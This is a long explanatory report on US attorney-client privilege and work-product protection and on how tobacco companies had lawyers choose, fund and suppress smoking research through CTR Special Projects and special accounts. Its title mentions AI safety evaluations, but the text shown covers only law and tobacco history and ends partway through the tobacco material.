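# Routing Corporate Risk Research Through Lawyers: From Tobacco to AI Safety Evaluations

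## What does legal privilege protect?

Some companies have their lawyers commission or supervise research into the dangers of their products. If a customer or a government later sues, the company can try to withhold unwelcome findings by claiming that they are part of its confidential dealings with its lawyers. US cigarette makers did this for decades, in part through the Council for Tobacco Research (CTR), where their lawyers chose the Special Projects.

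Companies that try to shield research by routing it through lawyers can invoke two protections in US law. Attorney-client privilege is the right to withhold confidential communications between lawyer and client made to get or give legal advice. Work-product protection shields material prepared because of actual or expected litigation, unless the other side shows a strong enough need for it. Lawyers often call both "privilege", but courts apply different tests to them, and neither clearly covers research findings.

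### Discovery and the privilege log

Both protections are exceptions to discovery, the stage of a US lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant documents and answer questions. In *Hickman v. Taylor* (1947), Justice Frank Murphy wrote for the US Supreme Court that either party may make the other "disgorge whatever facts he has in his possession". A manufacturer can be made to hand over relevant emails, memos and laboratory reports. A plaintiff who blames a product for an illness may have no other way to learn what the maker knew.

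A company that wants to withhold a document as privileged must list it in a privilege log, with the ground for withholding it. The company must also prove its claim. In an October 2025 order in *District of Columbia v. Meta Platforms, Inc.*, Judge Yvonne Williams of the D.C. Superior Court restated that, under the local rules, a log entry must describe the document well enough for the opponent to assess the claim, without revealing the protected content. If the two sides still disagree, the judge can read the document privately, in what is called in camera review. The weak point is that the opponent has to choose which entries to contest from descriptions the company wrote.

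### Attorney-client privilege and the company as client

Williams also listed the traditional elements of the privilege. A client must seek legal advice from a lawyer acting as a lawyer. The communication must relate to that purpose, and the client must make it in confidence. The protection is then permanent unless the client gives it up, and an opponent cannot overcome it by showing a strong need for the document.

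These elements are harder to apply to a corporation than to an individual, because it is unclear which of a corporation's thousands of employees speak as "the client". The Supreme Court addressed this problem in *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981). Upjohn, a drug maker, was investigating possible payments to foreign governments. Its lawyers sent managers a confidential questionnaire and then interviewed about 86 employees. Counsel told the Court at oral argument that the interviewers' handwritten notes mixed facts from the employees with the lawyers' own impressions and speculations.

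The Court held that the privilege covered what the employees told the lawyers. It rejected the "control group" test, under which only the senior people who would act on the advice count as the client. Duke Power later relied on this ruling to argue before the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, that its welding inspectors and their supervisors had an attorney-client relationship with company counsel. A company can make the same argument for a laboratory scientist.

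In the D.C. Circuit's *In re Kellogg Brown & Root, Inc.* (2014), known as KBR, Judge Brett Kavanaugh repeated the reasoning behind *Upjohn*. A lawyer has to gather the facts before giving advice, so the privilege must cover the information given to the lawyer as well as the lawyer's advice.

*Upjohn* also set a central limit on the privilege, which protects communications but not facts. A plaintiff's lawyer may not ask an engineer what she told the company's counsel about a brake test, but he may ask her whether the brakes failed. She cannot refuse to answer on the ground that she also told counsel. *In re Grand Jury* (2022), a Ninth Circuit ruling on tax advice, gives a more everyday example. A client may give his attorney the figures from his wage statement during a lawsuit, but that does not make the figures privileged.

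Telling a lawyer a fact does not make the fact secret, as some companies hope, but a document full of facts can still be privileged, which some of their opponents overlook. McGuireWoods' *Upjohn's Potentially Ambiguous Statement Leads Another Litigant Astray* (2025) describes a former deputy sheriff in Colorado who cited the *Upjohn* passage to seek notes taken by the county's lawyer, who had investigated her complaint. The law firm considers this a mistake, and the case law seems to support that view. The National Law Review reported that in a D.C. Circuit case involving the drug maker Boehringer, Kavanaugh accepted that underlying facts are unprotected but upheld the privilege for mostly factual messages, because employees had sent them to help counsel form legal advice.

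Companies can claim privilege even for communications that don't include a lawyer. The UCSF Industry Documents Library's *Privileged and Confidential Documents*, a guide to the tobacco companies' papers, explains the codes attached to withheld records. One code covers messages between two employees, neither of them a lawyer, that contain legal advice or serve to obtain it. Another covers communications with litigation consultants and informal experts. The codes record the companies' claims, which courts did not necessarily accept.

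### Work product

The second protection comes from a lawsuit over the sinking of the tug *J. M. Taylor* in the Delaware River on February 7, 1943, in which five of the nine crew drowned. Three days after the sinking, the owners and their insurers hired a law firm. One of its lawyers, Samuel Fortenbaugh, later took signed statements from the survivors with future lawsuits in mind. The representative of one dead seaman sued and demanded copies of the statements, along with an account of anything witnesses had told Fortenbaugh orally. The owners and Fortenbaugh refused, and the trial court held them in contempt.

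The Supreme Court sided with the lawyer, though it agreed with the plaintiff that attorney-client privilege does not cover what a lawyer learns from a witness while preparing for litigation. Justice Murphy wrote that a lawyer cannot prepare a case without some privacy, and that if opponents could collect a lawyer's papers on demand, much of what lawyers now write down "would remain unwritten".

The plaintiff argued that a corporation could pull a "dark veil of secrecy" over whatever it learned after an accident by having its attorneys and claim agents investigate. Murphy replied that discovery helps and hurts both sides, and that nobody had hidden the facts in this case. The survivors had testified at a public hearing, the owners had answered the plaintiff's other questions, and the plaintiff could interview the witnesses himself. Murphy's reply is a good one for a shipwreck with four survivors,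 but it is much weaker for corporate research when the only record of a fact is in the files of the company that measured it.

The Court held that a judge may order a lawyer to produce relevant facts that remain hidden in the lawyer's file if the other side cannot prepare its case without them. The rule-makers codified the doctrine several decades later (Blasie, 2018, *DePaul Law Review*). Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 26(b)(3) now covers documents that a party, its lawyer or its consultant prepares in anticipation of litigation. To get them, an opponent must show that it has a substantial need for the material and cannot obtain its substantial equivalent elsewhere without undue hardship (LexPlug, *Hickman v. Taylor*). Even then, the judge must protect the lawyer's mental impressions and legal theories from disclosure. Lawyers therefore distinguish opinion work product, which is very hard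 to obtain, from fact work product, which an opponent can obtain by showing need.

To decide whether a document is tied closely enough to litigation, courts usually apply the "because of" test, which the Ninth Circuit described in *In re Grand Jury*. A document qualifies if, given all the circumstances, its author created it because of anticipated litigation and would not otherwise have created it in substantially similar form. Litigation need not be the main motive. Reports on routine product testing should still not qualify, since the company would have run the same tests and written much the same report even if it expected no lawsuit.

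English law once extended privilege more widely. According to a 1939 practice manual quoted in a footnote in *Hickman*, an employee's routine reports were privileged only if the company's solicitor had asked that such reports always be prepared for his use and this was one of the reasons for preparing them. The House of Lords replaced this test in *Waugh v British Railways Board* (1979), which requires that litigation be the dominant purpose of the report.

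### Experts who work for the lawyer

Lawyers do not run experiments, so a company that wants to protect research needs the privilege to cover scientists too. It will cite *United States v. Kovel* (1961). Kovel, an accountant employed by a law firm, refused to answer questions about a client's finances, and a trial judge sentenced him to a year in prison for contempt. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, reversed. It reasoned that a lawyer may need an accountant to understand what a client tells him, much as he may need an interpreter for a client who speaks another language, and that the accountant's presence should not destroy the privilege.

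The *Kovel* court limited its own rule. If the client wants the accountant's advice "rather than the lawyer's, no privilege exists" (quoted in Golding Lawyers' *Kovel Letter Attorney Client Privilege Risk in IRS Voluntary Disclosure*). A toxicologist who explains to counsel what an existing tumour count means fits *Kovel* fairly well, but one who designs a new study because the company wants to know whether its product causes tumours looks much more like someone giving his own advice. Judges have repeatedly narrowed *Kovel* in the decades since.

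KBR helps companies somewhat more. Kavanaugh held that privilege covers interviews conducted by non-lawyers at the direction of a company's legal department. He added that the lawyers can be in-house, and that nobody has to use "magic words" about legal advice when speaking to employees. But the case concerned an inquiry into suspected fraud, in which the non-lawyers were collecting what employees already knew. KBR does not settle whether privilege also extends to people who generate new data for counsel.

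### When a communication has two purposes

Most corporate research serves some business purpose, and a message about it may go to counsel for legal reasons and to managers for commercial ones. When a communication has both legal and business aims, courts apply the primary-purpose test, which depends on whether it was made mainly for legal advice. Courts disagree about whether legal advice must be "the" primary purpose or only "a" primary purpose.

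Harry Barko, who had worked for the defence contractor KBR, accused the company of inflating costs and accepting kickbacks in wartime Iraq, and sought the records of its internal investigation. The trial judge reviewed the records privately and ordered KBR to produce them. He found that the company had investigated to comply with defence contracting rules and its own policy, and that the communications would have taken place even without a need for legal advice. The D.C. Circuit vacated the order. Kavanaugh wrote that it is often impossible to identify a single primary purpose when a communication has two, so a judge should ask whether legal advice was *a* primary purpose, "meaning one of the significant purposes". Under that test, privilege can cover an investigation even if regulations require it.

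The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, was more cautious. A company and its law firm had withheld papers from a grand jury, and the court refused their request to adopt the broader "because of" test from work-product law. Judge Kenneth Lee wrote that this test would tempt companies to "add layers of lawyers to every business decision" in the hope of escaping scrutiny later. The practice he warned against is close to the one this report examines. Lee saw merit in Kavanaugh's "a primary purpose" test but left open whether to adopt it, observing that it would change the result only in close cases, where the legal purpose is as significant as the non-legal one.

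| | "The primary purpose" | "A primary purpose" |
|---|---|---|
| What the judge looks for | The predominant purpose of the communication | Whether legal advice was one of its significant purposes |
| Legal and business aims of equal weight | Privilege doubtful | Privileged |
| Mainly a business document, with counsel copied in | Not privileged | Not privileged |

The Supreme Court agreed to review the Ninth Circuit's decision and heard argument on January 9, 2023. Two weeks later, it dismissed the case in one sentence as "improvidently granted" (*In re Grand Jury*, 2023), which left the split in place. The Court rarely gives reasons for such dismissals, according to National Law Review's *U.S. Supreme Court Dismisses as 'Improvidently Granted' Case* (2023). McGuireWoods' *Court Adopts A Favorable Privilege Standard But Unfavorable Work Product Standard*, which discusses a June 2019 ruling,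 found that most courts looked for the primary or predominant purpose and that only a handful had moved towards KBR. Whether a company can keep its research privileged may therefore depend a good deal on where the plaintiff files suit.

### How a company loses the protection

Waiver is the loss of protection, usually because the holder disclosed the material or relied on it in court. If a company reveals part of a privileged communication to gain an advantage in a lawsuit, the judge can order it to produce the rest on the same subject. But under the authorities that Williams followed, a company does not waive privilege merely because its public statements cover the same topic as the legal advice; it has to disclose a specific protected communication. The D.C. Circuit had already ruled similarly in a second KBR decision. According to Cadwalader's *DC Circuit Upholds Attorney Client Privilege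 Again* (2015), that decision made it much harder to argue that any mention of an internal investigation in litigation amounts to waiver.

Sharing a privileged document with another company normally waives the privilege too. The exception is the joint-defence or common-interest doctrine, which lets parties with a common legal interest, and their lawyers, exchange confidential material and still withhold it from everyone else. An entire industry can use it when its companies face the same lawsuits.

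Under the crime-fraud exception, a client loses the privilege by using a lawyer's advice to further a crime or fraud. In the District of Columbia, the party challenging the privilege must show probable cause that the client consulted the lawyer for help with a crime or fraud and that someone misused the lawyer's services. Courts there and some other courts extend the exception to other serious misconduct that undermines the adversary system.

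The best proof of the fraud may be in the disputed document, which the opponent has not seen. In *United States v. Zolin* (1989), the Supreme Court held that a judge may read the document in camera to decide whether the exception applies. The opponent must first offer enough facts for a reasonable person to believe in good faith that the reading may turn up evidence that it does.

### A lab result, an email and a memo

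Suppose a chemical company tests a solvent as part of its ordinary safety programme and finds tumours in 14 of 50 exposed rats and 3 of 50 controls. The laboratory report is neither privileged nor work product, even if the legal department keeps a copy, and the company must produce it if a plaintiff asks.

The chemist then emails the figures to the company's general counsel and asks whether the law requires a warning label. That email is probably privileged, although every number in it also appears in the report. If she also sends it to the marketing department and asks how the result will affect the launch, the email has both a legal and a business purpose, and the privilege claim is weaker. Counsel replies with a memo on the company's likely liability, which is privileged and, if the company expects a lawsuit, is also opinion work product. The plaintiff can still question the chemist under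 oath about how many rats had tumours.

The analysis changes if there was no routine test and counsel hires an outside laboratory to run the study after the first injury claim. The figures then first appear in a report to a lawyer. The company will invoke *Kovel* and the "because of" test. It can also cite Federal Rule 26(b)(4)(D), which ordinarily prevents an opponent from learning the facts known to a consulting expert who will not testify, except in exceptional circumstances. The plaintiff will answer that any responsible manufacturer would have run such a study anyway, and that he cannot get its equivalent elsewhere. The company will reply that he can run his own rat study. A judge may well reject that reply if the study takes two years and needs a compound that only the company makes.

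## How did tobacco lawyers choose and fund outside research?

In January 1954, several US cigarette companies founded the Tobacco Industry Research Committee and announced it in national newspapers in "A Frank Statement to the Public by the Makers of Cigarettes". They called people's health a responsibility "paramount to every other consideration in our business", said they believed cigarettes did no harm, and promised to support research into smoking. A scientist of national repute would run the committee, and a board of scientists "disinterested in the cigarette industry" would advise it. Magistrate Judge Boyle (1996) quoted these promises in *Sackman v. Liggett Group, Inc*, in which a smoker with cancer sued the cigarette maker Liggett.

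The committee became CTR in January 1964, according to SourceWatch's *Council for Tobacco Research*, and Liggett, which was not a founder, joined that year. CTR kept repeating the promise. Its chairman, James Glenn, told Congress in 1994 that it sought "scientific truth" about tobacco and health. CTR closed in 1999.

Most scientists who took CTR money got it through the grant-in-aid programme. They sent in proposals, and the Scientific Advisory Board, a panel of outside scientists, decided which ones to fund. The companies chose Special Projects on their lawyers' advice, without the board's involvement.

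The fullest account of this process is in the US Department of Justice's *United States' Preliminary Proposed Findings of Fact* (2003), which the government filed in its racketeering suit against the industry. It presents only the government's side, but it relies heavily on dated letters between the industry's lawyers. Judge Gladys Kessler (2006), in *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc*, accepted most of the government's case after a nine-month trial. The passages of her opinion reproduced in SourceWatch's *CTR Special Projects* describe the same arrangement, often in nearly the same words.

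### A way around the scientific board

The idea dates from late 1965, when the industry was under pressure from Congress and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). On November 18, Liggett's general counsel, Frederick Haas, reported that he and his counterparts at the other companies had suggested a new body to CTR's staff. It would consist mainly of the general counsels and would propose research to CTR. The staff would then judge whether the Scientific Advisory Board was likely to approve each proposal. If approval was unlikely, if time was short, or if the board had already rejected it, "the project would be handled independently". Haas warned that this would require money beyond CTR's 1966 budget.

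Seven weeks later an outside lawyer, John Russell, wrote to the president of Lorillard about a "master plan" for the industry's research. He divided the research into basic research, defensive needs and "adversary needs", by which he meant Congress and litigation. CTR would pay for some projects, and accounts run by the lawyers would fund the others.

Addison Yeaman, general counsel of Brown & Williamson, wrote in an April 1967 memo that "we have deliberately isolated SAB" (the board) from research it might consider controversial or adversarial. He wanted to continue this to protect the board's "scientific integrity and dignity", while moving some of its budget to Special Projects and to research directly on tobacco. The isolation helped the companies because board members never had to approve research that lawyers wanted for a lawsuit. They therefore had no occasion to object to it, and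 CTR kept the scientific reputation that made its name useful.

William Shinn, of the law firm Shook, Hardy & Bacon, apparently took a similar view. A Philip Morris research executive who heard him speak in November 1978 noted that Shinn considered Special Projects the best use of the industry's money and said CTR had acted as a "front" for them. Shinn added that CTR had sometimes been reluctant and had occasionally refused.

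### From proposal to payment

Two committees of lawyers ran the system. The Committee of Counsel consisted mainly of the general counsels of the six big cigarette companies: Philip Morris, R.J. Reynolds, Brown & Williamson, American, Lorillard and Liggett. Below it, the Ad Hoc Committee planned research and looked for witnesses. In January 1967, all eight of its members came from outside law firms, though public relations and research people joined later.

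Company lawyers suggested scientists they had come across, and CTR's staff and consultants sometimes recommended people to the lawyers. From the mid-1960s, Shook, Hardy & Bacon also built databases of the literature on smoking and health, which helped its lawyers find scientists whose views suited the industry's defence in court.

Shook, Hardy & Bacon then screened the proposals, as did Jacob, Medinger & Finnegan, which represented CTR, Reynolds, and Brown & Williamson. A lawyer at one of these firms would write to the general counsels to recommend a grant. In February 1974, for example, Shinn wrote that he and his colleague David Hardy "strongly recommend" $50,000 for Carl Seltzer's work at Harvard, which he considered valuable to the industry. According to the US Department of Justice, the lawyers who requested and monitored the research had no scientific training.

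Each general counsel replied for his own company, which could decline to take part. The companies that joined usually divided the cost by market share. No company wanted to pay alone. In March 1986, for example, Philip Morris agreed to support the researcher Theodor Sterling on condition that four other companies did too.

The project went to CTR's scientific director for review only after the companies had agreed to it. A CTR employee testified that she could not recall a project that the general counsels had approved and the director had not. But Edwin Jacob, of Jacob, Medinger & Finnegan, said at a 1981 meeting that if the director did not like a project, it "became a lawyers' special project" and the money came from an account outside CTR. His version fits better with Shinn's memory of occasional refusals. Either way, the director had little real power, since a refusal mainly affected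 which account the money came from.

Once the director had agreed, one of the law firms told CTR how the companies would fund the project. CTR gave the project a number and paid the scientist, or the scientist's institution, from a bank account used only for Special Projects. The companies paid into this account separately from their contributions to CTR's general budget.

CTR was poorly placed to resist this. Its treasurer testified in the US Department of Justice's *United States' Written Direct Examination of Lorraine Pollice* that it had only ten to fifteen employees in 1975. The minutes she kept show that some of the lawyers who approved Special Projects for their companies were also CTR directors. Ernest Pepples, general counsel of Brown & Williamson, attended board meetings as a director from at least 1985, and Arthur Stevens, general counsel of Lorillard, from at least 1987.

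### Who saw the results

The law firms tracked the research and reported on it to the general counsels. Hardy was circulating status reports by October 1966. Kessler found that the companies could read the scientists' papers before a journal or regulator received them, and that the funding gave the companies some say in what the scientists published.

Scientists were free to publish, however, and many did. CTR told them to acknowledge its support in different words than ordinary grant holders used, but the wording did not reveal that the industry had asked for the work. The published papers that Boyle examined gave a Special Project number but did not mention litigation or indicate that the Scientific Advisory Board had not approved the project. A doctor who read such a paper would have had little reason to suspect that lawyers had chosen the research.

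Accounts differ on whether CTR disclosed the projects elsewhere. Liggett told Boyle that CTR listed all its projects in its public annual reports. The US Department of Justice maintained that CTR left Special Projects out of these reports, which went to medical editors, university deans, libraries and the members of the Scientific Advisory Board. The government's version seems more likely because it is more specific and because the companies kept Special Projects separate from CTR's other work in most other ways.

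The lawyers' letters show them looking for scientists who were likely to produce something helpful, then concealing their own part in the choice. SourceWatch instead describes Special Projects as a place where the industry hid research that might show that smoking caused disease, as the plaintiff alleged in an earlier case, *Haines v. Liggett Group*. The letters contain much less about burying a finished Special Project because the results were bad. The companies had more reason to bury research from their own laboratories, which lawyers also vetted.

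### Three projects

In October 1968 Alexander Holtzman, a lawyer for Philip Morris, proposed a grant for Richard Hickey, whose application CTR had already rejected. Within three weeks Hardy had passed the recommendation to the general counsels of five companies. Hickey received the grant, and in April 1970 CTR's own associate scientific director, Robert Hockett, recommended a second year of funding through the lawyers. By the end of May, Philip Morris, Reynolds and Liggett had agreed to pay for it.

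Hickey was on a 1978 list of the industry's witnesses, and Philip Morris was still contributing to his research in 1979. In September 1986 Patrick Sirridge of Shook, Hardy & Bacon advised the companies to end the Special Project because Hickey no longer had a university post, which suggests that they had been paying partly for the university's name. Sirridge proposed that they instead pay Hickey $12,000 as a consultant for a year, from an account that the law firm held.

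Hans Eysenck, a psychologist at the University of London, had a similar start. The Scientific Advisory Board rejected his application in 1969. On December 24 of that year, Arthur Furst, a CTR consultant, wrote to Hardy and recommended Eysenck for a Special Project. Eysenck thought that a person's emotional make-up might be related to cancer, and the plan was to start with a pilot study of cancer in rats bred to differ in neurotic traits. The idea would appeal to a cigarette company because, if anxious people are more likely both to smoke and to develop cancer, a defence lawyer can argue that smoking is not to blame.

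Eysenck received Special Project money for various studies until 1986. He also had grants from the Scientific Advisory Board between 1973 and 1976, so the board evidently came to think some of his work deserved support. In 1978 Shinn and Jacob recommended paying him from one of the lawyers' accounts as well, and he too was on that year's list of witnesses.

The companies also supported a large study of Swedish twins by Rune Cederlöf and Lars Friberg. Comparing a twin who smokes with one who does not can help separate the effects of tobacco from those of heredity. In February 1975 American's general counsel agreed to help pay for preparing and publishing a monograph, on the understanding that it would become a Special Project once all the companies had approved it. Two years later Donald Hoel of Shook, Hardy & Bacon sent six general counsels his comments on a report from the Karolinska Institute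 in Stockholm. The researchers still planned to publish an article from the report on how smoking, environment and heredity interact. Hoel's letter is good evidence that the lawyers studied the findings before the article came out, though it does not show that they tried to change them.

### The lawyers' special accounts

The lawyers also controlled several "special accounts", which did not pass through CTR. According to the letters, a law firm held the money in these accounts, while Special Projects were paid for from a separate CTR bank account. SourceWatch conflates the two, describing Special Projects as payments from the special accounts. Jacob's firm managed the main special account, No. 4, until 1986, when Shook, Hardy & Bacon took over.

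Special Account No. 3 paid for an office where doctors analysed the medical literature, and for a central file that the companies' trial lawyers could use. No. 4 paid for consultants, expert witnesses and some research. A No. 5 existed by 1983, but less is known about it. The names can be confusing, because CTR's literature division had a bank account that its treasurer remembered as "special account number 1".

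Special accounts also paid for large grants to Harvard, UCLA, and Washington University, which received $2 million over five years from 1971. Shinn considered the Harvard grant a major public relations success.

In September 1981 Stevens, the Lorillard lawyer, asked Jacob why there were two systems, and another lawyer wrote down the answer. Some projects went to a special account because CTR's scientific director objected to them. In other cases Jacob was concerned about legal discovery. He mentioned the researchers Charles Spielberger and Domingo Aviado and said, "We did not want it out in the open." According to other notes on the meeting, he thought the lawyers should use Account No. 4 if they wanted to claim work product, because someone might subpoena CTR. Stevens worried that science had become "diluted and secondary to lawyers' interests".

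Haas had given a similar reason in 1975 for separating Account No. 3 from No. 4. The lawyers regarded the contents of No. 3 as their work product and "therefore, not subject to subpoena". Both men deliberately put research and files where they could later withhold them, and it is unusual to find lawyers describing this practice so directly.

The lawyers also tried to limit what they put in writing. At a meeting in January 1978, the general counsels were told not to discuss the details of Account No. 4 in writing and to telephone with any questions. If a company did not answer a letter by a given date, the others would assume that it agreed. In February, Shinn sent the general counsels a memorandum on the account's funding and added that they probably did not need to keep it once they were satisfied.

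### What it cost

Kessler found that payments into the Special Projects fund from 1966 to October 31, 1990 totaled $18,270,623.65. But the company shares in her finding, as SourceWatch quotes it, add up to about $16.25 million. The US Department of Justice had given a breakdown three years earlier, and comparing the two shows where the discrepancy is.

| Company | Kessler's finding, as SourceWatch quotes it | US Department of Justice |
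|---|---|---|
| R.J. Reynolds | $6,029,255.33 | $6,029,255 |
| Philip Morris | $5,837,923.49 | $5,837,923 |
| Brown & Williamson | $2,571,345.40 | $2,571,354 |
| American | $29,665.00 | $2,049,354 |
| Lorillard | $1,638,490.68 | $1,638,490 |
| Liggett | $144,254.75 | $143,830 |
| Sum of the shares | $16,250,934.65 | $18,270,206 |

Only American's share differs by more than a few hundred dollars. The government's figure for American is $2,019,689 higher, and using it makes the shares in Kessler's finding add up to her total to the cent. The error is therefore almost certainly in American's share, not the total. Perhaps an earlier table listed American's payments in two entries, $2,019,689 and $29,665, and someone dropped the larger one. The error may be in the opinion itself or in SourceWatch's copy.

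The fund spent less than $750,000 a year on average, a small sum for an industry of this size. Much of the money went to a few favoured recipients. Between 1981 and March 1988, Sterling's company alone received $2,549,111 for six Special Projects, about a seventh of everything the fund took in over 25 years.

The total leaves out the special accounts, so the companies spent more than this on research their lawyers chose. The government's breakdown shows Liggett, for example, paying for Special Projects only until 1975, but in 1984 Liggett was still making quarterly payments to Account No. 4.

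The companies kept funding Sterling after CTR's part in it ended around 1990. In March 1990 Stevens sent Shook, Hardy & Bacon a cheque for $46,461, Lorillard's share. He noted that this was "no longer a CTR project" and that the companies now paid for it directly through the law firm. Two years later the firm recommended an extension so that Sterling could continue analysing weaknesses in the evidence on smoking and disease.

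### What the lawyers looked for

*Lawyer control of the tobacco industry's external research program*, by Lisa Bero and colleagues (*Journal of the American Medical Association*, 1995), examined how the lawyers chose projects, using internal documents from Brown & Williamson and its parent, British American Tobacco. Some of the documents came from an anonymous source, and others from Congress and from the private papers of a former British American Tobacco officer. Bero and her colleagues concluded that scientific merit had played little role in the choice of projects, contrary to what the industry told the public about its review process.

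These documents came mostly from one corporate family, and an anonymous source may well choose the most damaging papers to leak. But letters the government later collected from all six companies show the same pattern. When the lawyers recommended a scientist, they tended to write about how useful the work would be. In April 1967 Shinn outlined a plan to support and publicise research on smoking as a relief from stress, and to present smoking as "right" for many people, even some prone to heart disease. Like this plan, Eysenck's work on personality, the twin study and Sterling's criticism of the statistics could each give a jury or a congressional committee a reason to doubt that cigarettes caused disease.

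The scientists may still have been competent. Liggett told Boyle that many of the projects also had support from bodies such as the National Cancer Institute and the American Cancer Society. If that is true, other funders thought well of some of the work. Bero's conclusion about why the lawyers picked projects could still hold, because a lawyer who wants a persuasive witness has good reason to prefer a respected scientist.

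Bero and colleagues found that the industry used the results to gain good publicity, draw attention away from the dangers of tobacco and influence policymakers, sometimes covertly. Kessler found that the Tobacco Institute, the industry's lobbying and publicity arm, presented scientists in its press releases as independent without revealing that they had received Special Projects or special account money. Funding research that was not about smoking could also earn useful goodwill. One of the scientists with the Washington University grant wrote to a senator praising the industry's support for basic cancer research, and the companies counted the letter as a benefit.

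Research grants also helped the lawyers build a supply of expert witnesses. The 1978 witness list includes Hickey, Eysenck, Seltzer and Sterling, who all had Special Projects at some point. Seltzer, whose Special Project began in 1974 and was renewed in 1988, appeared as a paid consultant under Account No. 4 in 1983. That account also paid experts to prepare statements. In February 1986, lawyers from five firms met at Shook, Hardy & Bacon to prepare for addiction cases. They discussed how the plaintiffs' experts had performed in two recent lawsuits, including one who knew nicotine pharmacology well but had little experience treating addicts.

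### The industry's explanation

The companies argued that their lawyers needed this research to defend them. Liggett told Boyle that Special Projects paid for work that a company thought would help in future lawsuits or congressional hearings, and that counsel recommended the work for that purpose. The argument has some merit, since smokers were suing over lung cancer and a defendant is entitled to find experts. Haas also wrote privately in 1975 that the work from the special accounts had been extremely important in defending such cases.

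Boyle did not believe that this explained Special Projects. He pointed out that the lawyers used the special accounts when they wanted research for a specific lawsuit or hearing. He also thought that a scientist or an executive could have done the lawyers' work on Special Projects, which was part of why he rejected Liggett's claim of attorney-client privilege. But the two systems were less separate than he suggested, since projects and scientists moved between them. Kessler later found that the companies had commissioned Special Projects specifically for possible use in litigation, which is closer to the industry's account.

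That explanation was awkward for the companies even where it was true. To claim work-product protection, they had to argue that they paid for the research because they expected to be sued. But for decades they had told the public that CTR existed to find out whether smoking was dangerous, and the scientists they chose for their defence had published under CTR's name. Boyle noted that by arguing this, Liggett had implicitly conceded that Special Projects were not independent.

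## How did lawyers control research inside the tobacco companies?

Scientists with Special Projects could publish what they found. The industry's lawyers worried more about what the companies' own scientists were writing, because an internal memo could show a jury that the company knew cigarettes were dangerous. In 1970 David Hardy of Shook, Hardy & Bacon wrote to Brown & Williamson's general counsel about a research conference that its parent, British American Tobacco (BAT), had held in Germany. The minutes mentioned lung cancer and emphysema as possible reactions to smoke. Hardy wrote that it was one thing for "known enemies" to call smoking dangerous, but that a document from either company's files that seemed to admit it "would likely be fatal to the defense". *Tobacco Firm Sought to Cull Studies as 'Deadwood'* (Los Angeles Times, 1994) quotes the letter. *Decades of Deceit* (Ciresi,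 Walburn and Sutton, 1999) quotes a further passage, in which Hardy warned that proof of what a company knew could also support punitive damages.

Two studies examine how lawyers controlled research inside the companies. *Lawyer control of internal scientific research to protect against products liability lawsuits* (Hanauer, Bero and colleagues, 1995) concentrates on Brown & Williamson. It uses the same leaked and donated papers as Bero's study of outside research, so most of its evidence comes from one corporate family. *Tobacco industry lawyers as “disease vectors”* (Guardino and Daynard, 2007) covers several companies and draws on court transcripts, case law and an online archive of internal industry documents. It found that lawyers sounded out company scientists' beliefs and tried to influence them, vetted in-house research, and told scientists not to publish damaging results. Studies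 like these can show that lawyers did such things but not how often, because when a lawyer read a report and passed it without comment, the review left little trace.

### Four different acts

Accounts of the tobacco lawyers often run together four acts that the law treats differently.

| Act | What privilege could cover |
|---|---|
| Seeking legal advice on a finding | The request and the advice, but not the finding |
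| Labelling a finding as legal | Nothing that would lack protection without the label |
| Preventing a study | The lawyer's advice against it, but not the fact that nobody did the study |
| Destroying a record | Never the destruction itself, and not the advice if the client wanted help with a crime |

A cigarette company was entitled to ask its lawyers about a finding. Preventing a study can serve a company better than legal privilege does, because no judge can order the company to hand over results that don't exist. However, the company then learns less about its own product, and a plaintiff can ask the jury why the company never did the research.

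### Sending science to the law department

Brown & Williamson helped pay for BAT's biological research and received reports on it. In two 1979 memos, its corporate counsel, J. Kendrick Wells, proposed sending these reports through the law department so that the company could claim they were produced for litigation. BAT would not try to separate papers meant for litigation from the rest before sending them. *Report of Special Master* (Gehan, 1997) quotes one of the memos, which Wells sent to Ernest Pepples that November. Gehan, whom a Minnesota judge had appointed to review the industry's privilege claims, listed the plan among apparent "maneuvers intended to 'create' privileges".

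The main problem with the plan is that Wells proposed to treat all the documents alike, even though he conceded that some would have nothing to do with litigation. Sending a document to a lawyer does not change why a scientist ran an experiment. If Wells had asked a BAT scientist a specific question in order to prepare a defence, the answer might well have qualified as work product.

By the 1990s the companies were claiming privilege for scientific papers on a large scale. Ciresi and colleagues, who represented Minnesota in its suit against the industry, counted more than 19,000 documents about research on smoking and health in R.J. Reynolds's privilege log, about 40% of everything it withheld. American Tobacco listed papers on subjects such as the causes of lung disease, which its researchers had prepared and sent to outside counsel. Brown & Williamson claimed privilege for about 6,000 documents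 containing factual information, arguing that counsel needed them to give advice.

*Upjohn* gives that last argument some support for what employees wrote to counsel, but not for the original reports in the laboratory's files. The counts come from the companies' opponents, and some entries about "research" may refer to genuine legal memos. But the companies caused much of this uncertainty by describing documents vaguely. R.J. Reynolds described more than 6,800 documents only in phrases like "scientific research" or "smoking and health issues".

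### Changing the words and holding back the papers

The most detailed account of lawyers editing and suppressing research is a 104-page memo written in 1985 by R.J. Reynolds's main outside law firm, Jones, Day, Reavis & Pogue. It covers some thirty years of research and draws on company documents and interviews with current and former employees. The firm was preparing to defend the company and had no obvious reason to make its client look worse than it was.

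A leading R.J. Reynolds lawyer told the company's scientists to use "alleged" whenever they referred to carcinogens, according to the Los Angeles Times' *RJR Lawyers Quashed Research, Memo Says*. Claude Teague, a company scientist, surveyed the cancer literature in 1953 and concluded that clinical studies tended to confirm a link between heavy smoking and lung cancer. He recalled that company lawyers said his report should not circulate.

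In the mid-1970s another scientist, John Reynolds, discovered how to remove carbon monoxide from cigarette smoke, and the lawyers barred him from publishing. He believed they feared that the company would then have to adopt a safer but potentially very expensive process. His guess is plausible, because a company that has shown it can make a product safer has more trouble defending the version it still sells. A lawyer who thinks mainly about lawsuits may therefore object to research that shows how to make a product safer, as well as to research that shows it is harmful.

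At Brown & Williamson, Wells edited a summary of the smoking and health debate by hand. *Act III, Scene 1*, one of the web pages on the leaked papers from the US television series Frontline, dismisses the edited summary as a public relations exercise. That may be fair, but company lawyers commonly edit position papers. Telling a scientist to write "alleged carcinogen" is more serious because it changes the scientific record that colleagues rely on. Privilege might protect a lawyer's comments on a draft and his reasons for them, but it would not protect the data.

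### Stopping a study, or asking not to hear about it

By June 1984, Wells wanted lawyers involved much earlier. He wrote that they should take a direct part in all BAT's work on smoking and health, "from conception through every step of the activity". In February 1986 he reviewed BAT's projects and noted that No. 430 would apparently investigate how the respiratory tract retains smoke particles. "Such data could be used by the plaintiff," he wrote.

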